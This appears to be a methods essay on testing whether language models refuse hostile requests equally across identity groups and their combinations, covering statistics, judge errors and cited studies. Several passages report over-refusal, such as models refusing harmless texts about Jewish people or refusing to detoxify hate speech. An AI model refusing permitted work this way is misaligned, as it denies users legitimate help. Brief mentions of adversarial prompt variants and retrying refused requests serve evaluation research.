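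The models' d′ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama 70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 2.88. The requests covered harm in general, and the three commercial models answered only 28–30 of them under each prompt, compared with 850 for the open models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which model is best.

Small samples cause another problem, because z is infinite at refusal rates of 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each count of requests. A perfect score then gives a d′ of 4.0 on 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests but 5.6 on 200 of each, so groups need equal numbers of requests for their scores to be comparable.

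Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted only explicit refusals, so a model that answered a request for a hateful joke with a harmless one about airport queues would get no credit.

### An audit of both errors

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured false refusals and harmful compliance in 21 open models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The models included several generations of Llama and Qwen, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Gemma 2, Mistral, Falcon 3, Yi 1.5, and regional models such as Airavata from India and Jais and Silma from the Middle East.

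The prompts came from four public collections. ToxiGen has about 251,000 texts on 13 groups, and half of the texts are hateful. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless requests that look risky and 655 harmful ones. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and Qwen2.5-32B served as a second judge.

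On OR-Bench, refusing more harmless requests did not go with complying less often with harmful ones. The correlation across models was −0.03.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas used ToxiGen to compare groups, and concluded that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Their figures offer little support for that conclusion. Their table shows harmful compliance for six of the 13 groups, and its last row averages all the other models they list.

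| Model | Mental disability | Physical disability | Women | Jewish people | Black people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 8.99% | 3.95% | 4.58% | 3.69% | 3.00% | 3.95% |
| Silma-9B | 3.14% | 2.47% | 3.65% | 2.69% | 2.91% | 2.20% |
| Jais-7B | 2.52% | 2.08% | 3.80% | 2.54% | 2.00% | 1.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.59% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.04% |
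| Average without Airavata | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.47% | 0.39% | 0.35% | 0.24% |

The disability gap comes mostly from one model, Airavata. Without that model, the average for mental disability is in the middle of the range, and the average for physical disability is near the bottom.

False refusal rates varied more between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless texts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

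Al Hasan and Biswas also checked whether some groups had higher refusal rates only because more of the texts about them were hateful. They calculated each group's refusal rate separately for hateful and harmless texts, then combined the two rates in the same proportions for every group. This changed Llama-3-8B's rates by at most 1.2 percentage points. Testers who use identical templates for every target don't need this adjustment. The audit covers only single groups, not combined identities.

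### Refusing to clean up hate speech

Some legitimate tasks require a model to work with hateful text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive posts while keeping the meaning. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, Mixtral 8×7B and a smaller Mistral model. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 on one of three English datasets to 32.5% for Mixtral on another.

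To compare targets, they divided each category's share of the false refusals by its share of the dataset. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies and 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refuses 10% of posts overall would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. The ratios varied by model. For sexual orientation, the ratio was 1.43 for GPT-4o mini but 0.70 for Mixtral.

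The ratios don't show that the name of the group caused the refusals. Refused posts were generally more toxic than average, and posts about nationality may have been more toxic than the others. Im and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it rewrote the post but added moral advice, so the refusal rates are higher than they would be under a stricter definition.

The experiment was repeated with five of the models in five other languages. GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of Chinese posts, while Gemma 2 refused over 40% of Spanish ones. The posts in each language came from different datasets, so language may not be the main reason for the difference.

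### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a model refuses 80% of hostile requests about one group and 70% about another. Testers usually want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two separate sets of requests, the number needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

An interaction is harder to detect than a difference between two refusal rates because it involves four uncertain rates. If the model refuses 80% of requests about white men, white women and Black men but 70% about Black women, the interaction is 10 percentage points. Detecting it takes about 540 requests per target, almost four times the total needed to compare two rates. With 290 per target, the chance of detecting it is about 50%. The statistics blog Data Colada gives 51% for a similar design.

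Smaller interactions take much more data to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that, for the same total sample, an interaction has twice the standard error of a simple difference. If the interaction is also half as large as the difference, detecting it takes 16 times as much data. Here, detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 9,300 requests. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the simple difference would have only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction, and a significant estimate would, on average, be more than three times its true size.

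The earlier plan for 545 pairs of groups allowed 20 hostile requests per pair. That is plenty to estimate an average across all pairs, but too few to judge any single pair. If the model refuses 16 of the 20, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Even if it refuses all 20, its true compliance rate could be as high as 14%.

**Pairing.** Using the same templates for both groups saves a lot of requests, because some templates are easier to refuse than others whatever the target. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two targets in the same templates:

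SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

SE is the standard error and r is the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, a tester would need about 147 templates instead of 290 to tell 80% from 70%. If every template that failed for the better-protected group also failed for the other, about 71 would be enough. To estimate an interaction, the tester can calculate the difference between the two gaps within each template, then average these differences over templates.

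Models often answer the same request differently, so averaging several answers to each request also reduces noise. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds there, because the choice of questions also adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to reduce the randomness, because that can change the model's behaviour and may even increase the variance.

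**Paraphrases.** Ten versions of one joke provide less information than ten independent tests. Suppose 290 requests consist of 29 jokes in ten versions each, and scores for versions of the same joke have a correlation of 0.5. The requests then provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Its solution is to resample whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating the uncertainty.

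### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing 545 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 27 false alarms even if the model treated every pair alike. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a pair is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.00009. With that threshold, distinguishing a rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 840 requests per group instead of 290.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/545, the next with 0.05/544 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs it flags. It finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.05/545, then flags every pair up to that rank.

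If the four smallest p-values are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 and all the others are above 0.05, Holm flags one pair and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for weak spots, as long as the tester then checks the flagged pairs with new templates. Holm is safer for claiming that a model fails on a particular pair. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, offers both corrections and calculates sample sizes.

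### Fairness gerrymandering

Testing only single groups avoids most of these costs, but it can miss even an extreme failure. Imagine a model that produces this pattern of refusals, with equally many requests about each target:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model refuses at the same rate for both sexes and both races, yet it writes every insult requested about Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) used essentially this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The hiring figures that passed the four-fifths test on each attribute still had small gaps by sex and race, but here those gaps are exactly zero, so no number of single-attribute tests would reveal the problem.

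*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that the problem also appeared in later experiments, where common methods for making software fair often met the requirements for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations.

To find the worst-treated group without checking every combination, Kearns and colleagues try to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, the system refuses half of all requests, so always guessing "refusal" is right 50% of the time. The rule "compliance if the target is Black women, otherwise refusal" is right 75% of the time. Whenever such a rule beats a constant guess, the system treats either the group the rule picks out or everyone else differently from the average. Finding unfairness is therefore nearly the same problem as learning to predict decisions, so standard prediction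 software can do the search.

They also proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find the worst-treated subgroup in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already define about a million combinations. In practice, simple regression often works. They used it to train a system that predicts high rates of violent crime, with data from 1,994 American communities and 18 attributes related to race. One program repeatedly searched for the worst-treated subgroup, and another adjusted the predictions in response. Reducing the measured unfairness from 0.025 to zero raised the error rate from about 12% to 21%.

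A refusal test is small enough to avoid the computational problem. The four attributes discussed earlier give 8,711 targets, counting every combination of one to four, and a computer can compare their refusal rates almost instantly. Collecting and judging the replies takes longer. The prediction method is still useful for spotting patterns, such as most failures involving women from a few countries. But the worst-scoring target among thousands will look bad partly by chance, so it needs a second test with new requests.

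Testers should not copy the way Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness, though. They multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and cap the result. With a cap of 0.02, a group that makes up a quarter of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 8 percentage points, while a group that makes up 2% can differ by any amount. They do this because data on small groups is too scarce for reliable estimates. Someone testing a chatbot can write as many requests about Mandaeans as about women, and so doesn't need to discount small groups.

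### Errors of automated judges

Most large tests use another language model to classify the replies. These judges are good at recognising a plain refusal but much worse at deciding whether any other reply is harmful. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the two judges' false refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for harmful compliance rates was only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. That difference is about six times the largest gap between groups for this model.

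Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them checked 50 cases in which the two judges, Llama and Qwen, disagreed. That author reportedly sided with Llama in 47 cases and with Qwen in 41. The two figures can't both be right, because they should add up to no more than 50.

Other studies found the same weakness. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal for 97.9% of 2,376 Gemini responses, but switching judges raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a study of safety in Bangla, two judges agreed on whether the model had complied in only 48.2% of 24,267 responses. The judges interpreted partial answers differently, and sometimes marked a reply as compliance while rating its degree of compliance as zero.

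Newer models are harder to score because they often decline part of a request and help with the rest. A person checked 105 replies from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gupta and Tanwisuth. The automated judge matched 18 of the 21 replies that the person labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. It labelled 15 of those 27 as compliance. The judge was given only the reply, so it sometimes could not tell a direct answer from a safe alternative. Giving it the request and examples of partial refusal should help.

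Testers can also correct the overall rate. They have people label a sample of replies, estimate how often the judge is right, and calculate

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. If the judge flags 10% of replies, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.65 = 7.7%. This judge would flag 5% of replies even from a model that never complied. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that reusing it for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors there.

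The judge may also catch harmful replies about some groups more often than others. Suppose a model complies with 30% of hostile requests about each of two groups, and the judge catches 95% of the harmful replies about one but 80% of those about the other. The measured rates would be 28.5% and 24%, and collecting more replies would not remove the gap. People therefore need to label replies about every type of target, paying extra attention to partial refusals. For generic insults, testers can also replace the group's name with a neutral placeholder before passing the reply to the judge. This wouldn't work for stereotypes, because the judge needs the group's name to recognise them.

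### Floor and ceiling effects

A test can be too easy to reveal differences between groups. On ToxiGen, all but four of the models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit complied with hateful prompts about 1% of the time or less for every group. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.22% of these prompts overall, but with 29.7% of OR-Bench's harmful requests. Its low ToxiGen rates for all 13 groups may therefore reflect easy prompts more than how well it protects those groups.

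Refusal rates near 100% also make interactions very expensive to measure. The approximate number of requests needed to detect an interaction of 1.0 in log-odds depends on how often the model refuses:

| Typical refusal rate | Requests per target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 130 |
| 95% | 660 |
| 99% | 3,200 |

Measuring in percentage points avoids the large numbers but can create a false interaction. If a model refuses 90% of requests to insult white men, and making the target Mexican or female adds 1.5 each to the log-odds of refusal, the refusal rate rises to 97.6% with either attribute and 99.4% with both. The second attribute appears to add almost nothing only because the rate is already close to 100%.

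The best solution is to include requests that the model refuses about half the time, such as milder jokes whose harm is less obvious. Testers should choose these requests using a different model or separate trial runs, because selecting requests by their results and then reporting the same results would bias the scores. More evasive wording would also lower the refusal rate, but then the test would measure framing as well. If a model still refuses everything, the tester can report only an upper limit on its compliance rate. After 300 refusals out of 300, for example, the true rate is probably below 1%.

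## Testing combined identities

The most direct evidence on whether refusals extend to combined groups comes from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, by Adel Khorramrouz and Sharon Levy. They sent the same hostile requests about single groups and about combinations of them to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Few other researchers have made this comparison.

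### Refusal rates for pairs and their parts

Khorramrouz and Levy started from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, most of them synthetic. They picked short harmful prompts that would make sense for any group and replaced the group's name with a blank. This gave 800 templates for requesting content that demeans the group, such as a joke, an essay or a news report. They filled the blank with 41 single groups: 5 genders, 5 sexual orientations, 10 religions and 21 nationalities.

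Among nationalities, the models refused most often for Mexicans and least often for Americans, Canadians and the French; among religions, most often for Jewish people and least often for Taoists; and among genders, most often for transgender men and women and least often for other men and women. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders.

They built the combined groups from these extremes by pairing each of four genders with each of four nationalities and two religions, which gave 24 groups, such as Mexican men and Taoist women. They left out sexual orientation because no orientation had a consistently high refusal rate. They inserted each combined group into the same randomly chosen half of the templates, for 9,600 requests in total.

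To classify the replies, the researchers first searched for each model's stock phrases of refusal, which settled about 72% of cases. Each model then sorted the rest of its own replies into refusal, partial refusal and compliance. A "partial refusal" here does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning, so it is a form of compliance. As a check, two graduate students labelled 500 replies. The automatic labels had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 98% for full refusals but only about 54% for the other two classes. The results for combined groups concern full refusals, which the automatic labels identified reliably.

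Khorramrouz and Levy report these results for GPT-4o and Llama:

| Pair | Example | Refusal rate for the pair | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highly refused groups | Mexican transgender men | Usually between the two | Average |
| Highly refused nationality or religion, with men or women | Mexican men | Usually between the two | Average |
| Less refused nationality or religion, with a transgender group | French transgender women | Often well above the nationality or religion alone; in GPT-4o, sometimes above both | Maximum, or sum where it is above both |
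| Less refused nationality or religion, with women | Canadian women | Close to the higher of the two | Maximum |
| Less refused nationality or religion, with men | American men | Close to the lower of the two | None |

Mexican women were the only exception in the second row. The researchers suggest this may reflect the marginalized position of women in Mexico. Their explanation implies that the models refused more often for Mexican women than for either Mexicans or women.

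None of these types of pair typically had a lower refusal rate than both of its parts, which is reassuring. But the low refusal rates for some majority groups are still a problem, because Khorramrouz and Levy showed with Llama that a gap in protection for one group can also endanger groups that the model protects well.

### Which rule fits best

The sum rule fits the results worst. Refusal rates were high for both Mexicans and transgender men, so the rule predicts a higher rate for Mexican transgender men than for either group alone, but the combined rate usually wasn't higher than both. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because having little room to rise wouldn't make the rate fall.

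Choosing between the average and the maximum is harder. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests that name no particular group, 92% of those about Mexicans and 95% of those about transgender men. For Mexican transgender men, the sum rule predicts 98%, the maximum 95% and the average 94%. With 400 requests, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the test can usually distinguish the sum from the average, but not the average from the maximum.

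Khorramrouz and Levy also compared each mixed pair with its two parts. The pair's refusal rate differed significantly from that of the less protected group, but not from that of the more protected one. This fits the maximum rule, but it could also fit the average rule, which predicts that a pair falls somewhat below its more protected part, because the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In the sample that people labelled, 86% of replies were full refusals. At that rate, comparing 400 requests about a pair with 800 about one of its parts would usually miss a gap of less than about six points.

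A simpler reading fits much of the table. A request about "Mexicans" leaves gender open, and stating the gender raises or lowers the refusal rate. Naming men never seems to raise it, while naming women or transgender people usually does, with Jewish women as the clearest exception. This reading is close to the sum rule, but it starts from the refusal rate for the group with no gender stated. It agrees with Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that models rely heavily on gender when they simulate opinions.

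The same data could provide a better test. If the 24 groups form a complete grid of four genders by six nationalities and religions, researchers can compare the pairs with one another, so that every target has two stated attributes. An additive model would have to reproduce all 24 refusal rates from nine numbers, so a good fit would be fairly strong evidence for it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

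The random half of the templates may have been slightly easier or harder to refuse than the full set. If the single-group rates come from all 800 templates, this could shift every combined rate by about two percentage points in the same direction. A small downward shift could place a pair's rate between the rates of its two groups even if the maximum rule were correct. Recalculating the single-group rates on the same 400 templates would remove the problem.

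Some requests meant to test a single group describe people by two attributes. One concerns Japanese people with a physical disability, and another concerns men who are separated from their partners. With a combined group, the same templates give three attributes. A few templates also become ungrammatical when a plural group fills the gap.

Unusual phrases are another possible cause. People rarely write about Taoist transgender men, and a model might treat such a specific target as a sign of hostile intent. That could help explain why GPT-4o sometimes refused more often for a pair that included a transgender identity than for either identity alone, but not why some pairs had lower refusal rates than their more protected identity had alone.

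Khorramrouz and Levy sent each request only once, at settings where a model's answer can vary between runs, but this random variation largely cancels out over 400 templates. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer a survey about abortion as 627 personas in each of three runs. The model refused for 52, 64 and 55 of them, a range of about two percentage points.

In that study, the personas were not targets of abuse, but Llama refused most often when they combined several markers of vulnerability, such as being young, religious and not white. This points to a more serious gap in the evidence, because Khorramrouz and Levy used only hostile requests. The high refusal rates they found for transgender pairs could therefore reflect a general reluctance to write about those people. Testing harmless versions of the same requests would settle this.

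Finally, the models may have seen some of the pairs during refusal training. WildGuardMix is public, so a developer could have trained on the original prompts too. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle combinations missing from training.

### Abuse that is specific to a combined group

The templates had to make sense for any group, so they could not test stereotypes that apply only to a particular combination. Research on detecting hate speech suggests that such content could be much harder to recognize. In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small language model, to classify text from a public hate speech dataset, then measured its accuracy for each target.

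| Target | Training examples | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1,580 | 79% | 81% |
| Women | 1,652 | 65% | 73% |
| Black women | 144 | 45% | 41% |
| Gay people | 580 | 71% | 67% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% | 43% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 47% | 74% |

Word overlap is the share of the most frequent words in texts about a target that are also among the most frequent words in the rest of the data.

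Using the classifier's overall accuracy of 78% as the baseline, the sum rule predicts 76% accuracy for Black women. The measured accuracy was 35 points lower. The researchers included only targets with at least 25 test texts, so the margin of error is at most about 19 points, which is too small to explain the shortfall.

Shah and colleagues attribute the uneven accuracy to differences in the amount of training data and in the language that people use against each group. Both probably contributed, as adding examples about Black people improved the classifier's accuracy for that group. But they can't fully explain the uneven accuracy. There were as many examples about East Asian people as about Black women, with almost the same word overlap, yet the classifier's accuracy for East Asian people was 74%. The abuse of Black women may have relied on stereotypes that the classifier could not learn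 from abuse of Black people or women in general.

Shah and colleagues closed part of the gap by changing the classifier so that it also judged whether each word had a hateful sense in its context. Accuracy rose to 59% for Black women and 57% for gay men, while overall accuracy fell by one point.

*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) reported a similar problem in an earlier generation of text-writing models. It measured the sentiment of text the models wrote about people of different genders, religions and disabilities, and found that bias for individual combinations was not easy to estimate from the single categories. The ranking of groups also changed with trivial additions to the prompt, so some of the apparent interactions may have depended on wording.

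These models are much weaker than current ones, and recognising abuse is a different task from refusing to write it. Still, a chatbot that does not recognise a remark as abuse is probably less likely to refuse to write it, which is another reason to score stereotypes separately from generic insults.

### Changing one attribute, then two

Souani and colleagues used a word-replacement test called HINTER to measure how often errors appear only when identities are combined. They replaced identity words in texts that models had to classify, and called an error hidden if replacing two words at once changed the model's answer but replacing either word alone did not.

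In one example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative. Its answer stayed the same when HINTER changed only "British" to "Pakistani" or only "people" to "trans women", but it classified the review as positive when HINTER made both changes.

Replacing words automatically produces many bad sentences. HINTER therefore compares the grammatical structure of each new text with that of the original. It discarded 97.6% of roughly 132 million texts because their structure differed too much. When the researchers also ran the discarded texts on 16 models, about nine in ten of the apparent errors came from those texts. Filling templates with combined groups also produces bad sentences, though the problem is milder.

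Among the valid double replacements, 14.6% changed the model's answer, and 16.6% of those errors were hidden. Conversely, about 17% of the single replacements that changed an answer had no corresponding error among the double replacements, so testing only combinations would have missed them.

The share of hidden errors depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Possible labels | Model | Answers changed by double replacement | Share of these errors hidden |
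|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 2 | GPT-3.5 | 7.1% | 28.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 2 | Llama 2 | 3.5% | 28.4% |
| Labelling EU laws by topic | 100 | GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | 0.5% |
| Labelling EU laws by topic | 100 | Llama 2 | 89.6% | 1.4% |

A law can have several of the 100 topics, so an answer can change in many ways. A single replacement usually changed it, which left almost no errors hidden. Refusing or complying is more like judging a film review, because there are only two main outcomes, so the film reviews are a better guide to refusals than the overall figure of 16.6%. However, hidden errors can occur even when the effects of two attributes simply add.

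Not every changed answer was a sign of bias, either. In another example, HINTER treated "cute" as a word about someone's body and changed it to "manly", but the review was describing the film *The Aristocats*. A model could reasonably give a different answer for the changed sentence. Replacing two neutral words in the same texts would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to identity.

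The 18 models were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 classifiers, which the researchers made by training four small models on each of four legal tasks. None of the tasks involved refusing a request, so HINTER's main value for refusal testing is its method.

### Comparing combined and single categories

Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, compared whole categories of bias. Their dataset, CLEAR-Bias, has seven single categories, including age, disability and religion, and three combined ones: ethnicity with socioeconomic status, gender with sexual orientation, and gender with ethnicity. Each category has 20 basic prompts. In half of them the model must choose between two answers, and in the other half it must complete a sentence. The dataset also has 4,200 versions of these 200 prompts designed to get around a model's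 safeguards.

The researchers tested models ranging from small ones, such as Gemma 2 and Phi-4, to GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. They recorded whether each model declined, challenged the bias, or chose an answer that matched or reversed the stereotype. Biases about combined groups, age and disability were among the most prominent.

One prompt describes two customers in an expensive shop, a rich white person and a poor Black person, and asks which of them an employee is watching. A model that associates theft only with poverty or only with being Black would choose the poor Black person. That choice therefore does not show that combining the attributes makes bias worse. Testing for such an effect would also require prompts about a poor white person and a rich Black person.

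The categories also contain different scenarios, so the combined ones may involve stronger stereotypes. With 20 basic prompts in each category, one prompt can change a model's score by five percentage points. Cantini and colleagues give testers a good reason to include combined groups, but their comparison doesn't show whether a model protects Black women less than we would expect from how it treats Black people and women separately.

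### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Khorramrouz and Levy's comparison on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest recent test, *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two models to edit images of AI-generated faces to make the person look, for example, Hispanic and gay. They combined four racial or ethnic identities with two sexual orientations and requested all eight combinations for 1,002 faces, with up to five tries per request.

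OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused about 24% of the 8,016 requests on every try, while Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused only five requests. The OpenAI model refused more often when the request contained "gay" than when it contained "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and white ones. The requests were not openly insulting, so a refusal could be either an attempt to avoid stereotypes or a response to the word "gay" itself.

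The OpenAI model also sometimes refused a request on one try and complied on another. This matters for hostile requests because users can try again. If a model has a 90% chance of refusing on each independent try, it has a 41% chance of complying at least once in five tries. Users could therefore still easily get hostile content about a combined group with a high average refusal rate, so testers should also report the share of requests that a model refuses every time.

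*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports bias in newer text models' decisions by gender and race, but not refusal rates for these groups. For a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, the bias score was 17.6 percentage points higher for Black women than for Black men, but 12.8 points lower for white women than for white men. These two gaps differ by 30.4 points, which is the interaction between race and gender, compared with 6.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An interaction as large as Gemini's would make separate scores for race and gender almost useless for predicting how a model treats Black women. However, the published scores have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

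## Testing groups absent from safety training

A model trained without refusal examples about Mexican women was probably trained on some about women and some about Mexicans. But its training data may include none about Mandaeans, in which case it can refuse to mock them only by applying what it learned about other groups. Refusal training data is rarely public, but researchers who build hate-speech classifiers, which label text as hateful or harmless, choose their own training data and can leave a group out on purpose.

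### Transfer between groups in hate-speech detection

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, divided hateful posts and comments from four English datasets into ten collections by target. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten. Here are the F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the groups:

| Trained on hate against | Black people | Jewish people | LGBTQ+ people | Muslims and Arabs | Women |
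|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78 | 33 | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Jewish people | 21 | 80 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22 | 20 | 72 | 15 | 29 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 39 | 57 | 28 | 77 | 30 |
| Women | 49 | 45 | 57 | 42 | 70 |

Across all ten collections, the classifiers averaged 69 on the group they had trained on and 32 on the others. About 30% of the texts were hateful, so even a program that flagged every text would score 46. A classifier that scores 32 misses about two-thirds or more of the hateful texts, unless its flags are less accurate than random guesses.

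The best predictor of transfer was whether two groups shared an attribute. Scores averaged 42 for pairs that shared one, such as Black and Asian people, and 28 for other pairs. When Yoder and colleagues pooled the groups by attribute, a classifier trained on race scored 74 on religion but only 42 on gender and sexuality. They suggest that people who post hate often blur race and religion, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group.

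A group's social power mattered less. A classifier trained on hate against marginalized groups scored 73 on those groups and 61 on dominant ones, such as men and white people. Results for training on hate against dominant groups are harder to interpret because that dataset was 21 times smaller.

Differences in dataset size also affect the comparison between single groups. The dataset about women was the largest, and its classifier transferred best, with an average of 46. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier for men averaged 33 after training on 1,832 texts, while the one for LGBTQ+ people averaged 21 after training on 10,544.

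Larger models have the same weakness. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B to mark threats in real posts. The model scored 74 on similar posts, but 57 on synthetic posts that combined the same kinds of threat with other targets. For example, it recognised a post saying lesbians "should be shot" as a threat, but missed the same words about Indigenous Australians.

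Calabrese and colleagues also built a benchmark of eight tests, some of which use targets missing from the training data, such as Mongolians and Nepalese people. The best version of Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B scored 50, compared with over 75 for models tested on ordinary posts. Part of this drop is due to errors in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the labels are wrong. Replacing most of the training data with synthetic posts, in which each insult appeared equally often with every target, raised scores by only about three points.

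*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier designed to adapt to new target groups. A filter removes information that reveals which group a post is about, so the classifier has to judge how the post talks about people rather than who they are. A second network produces a filter for each new group from a numerical representation of its name, and names with similar representations get similar filters. When Muslims and white people were the held-out groups in one dataset, the method reached an F1 of 73, compared with 36–69 for five earlier methods. On a second dataset, it scored one point below the best earlier method in one test and two points above it in the other.

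Chen and colleagues also report small differences in error rates between groups, but they compare each group only with the average for the test posts. A good result therefore shows that the classifier treated the held-out groups alike, but not that it treated them as well as the training groups. Hiding the target would also make it harder to recognise a remark that demeans only one group.

### Identical sentences about 125 groups

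A classifier may transfer poorly to a new group because it doesn't recognise the group's name or because people attack that group in a different way. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, separated these causes by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same templates, which gave 7,668 hateful sentences about each group. With positive and neutral sentences, the total was about 1.34 million. They tested moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

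Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1. The averages for the hateful sentences differed considerably between attributes:

| Attribute | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.74 |
| Disability | 0.72 |
| Age | 0.60 |
| Class | 0.58 |
| Education | 0.56 |

Low scores for class and education may reflect common definitions of hate speech, which often leave them out. The 0.07 gap between race and disability is harder to interpret because the list of groups includes slurs as well as neutral names. Slurs tend to raise the score, so an attribute with more slurs on the list would have a higher average.

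The systems also scored the same sentences differently. For hateful sentences about Christians, Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.97, while Perspective gave 0.59. These scores aren't fully comparable, because some systems report their confidence that a text breaks the rules and others rate the text on a scale. But even within one model, the threshold for classifying a sentence as hate speech varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians.

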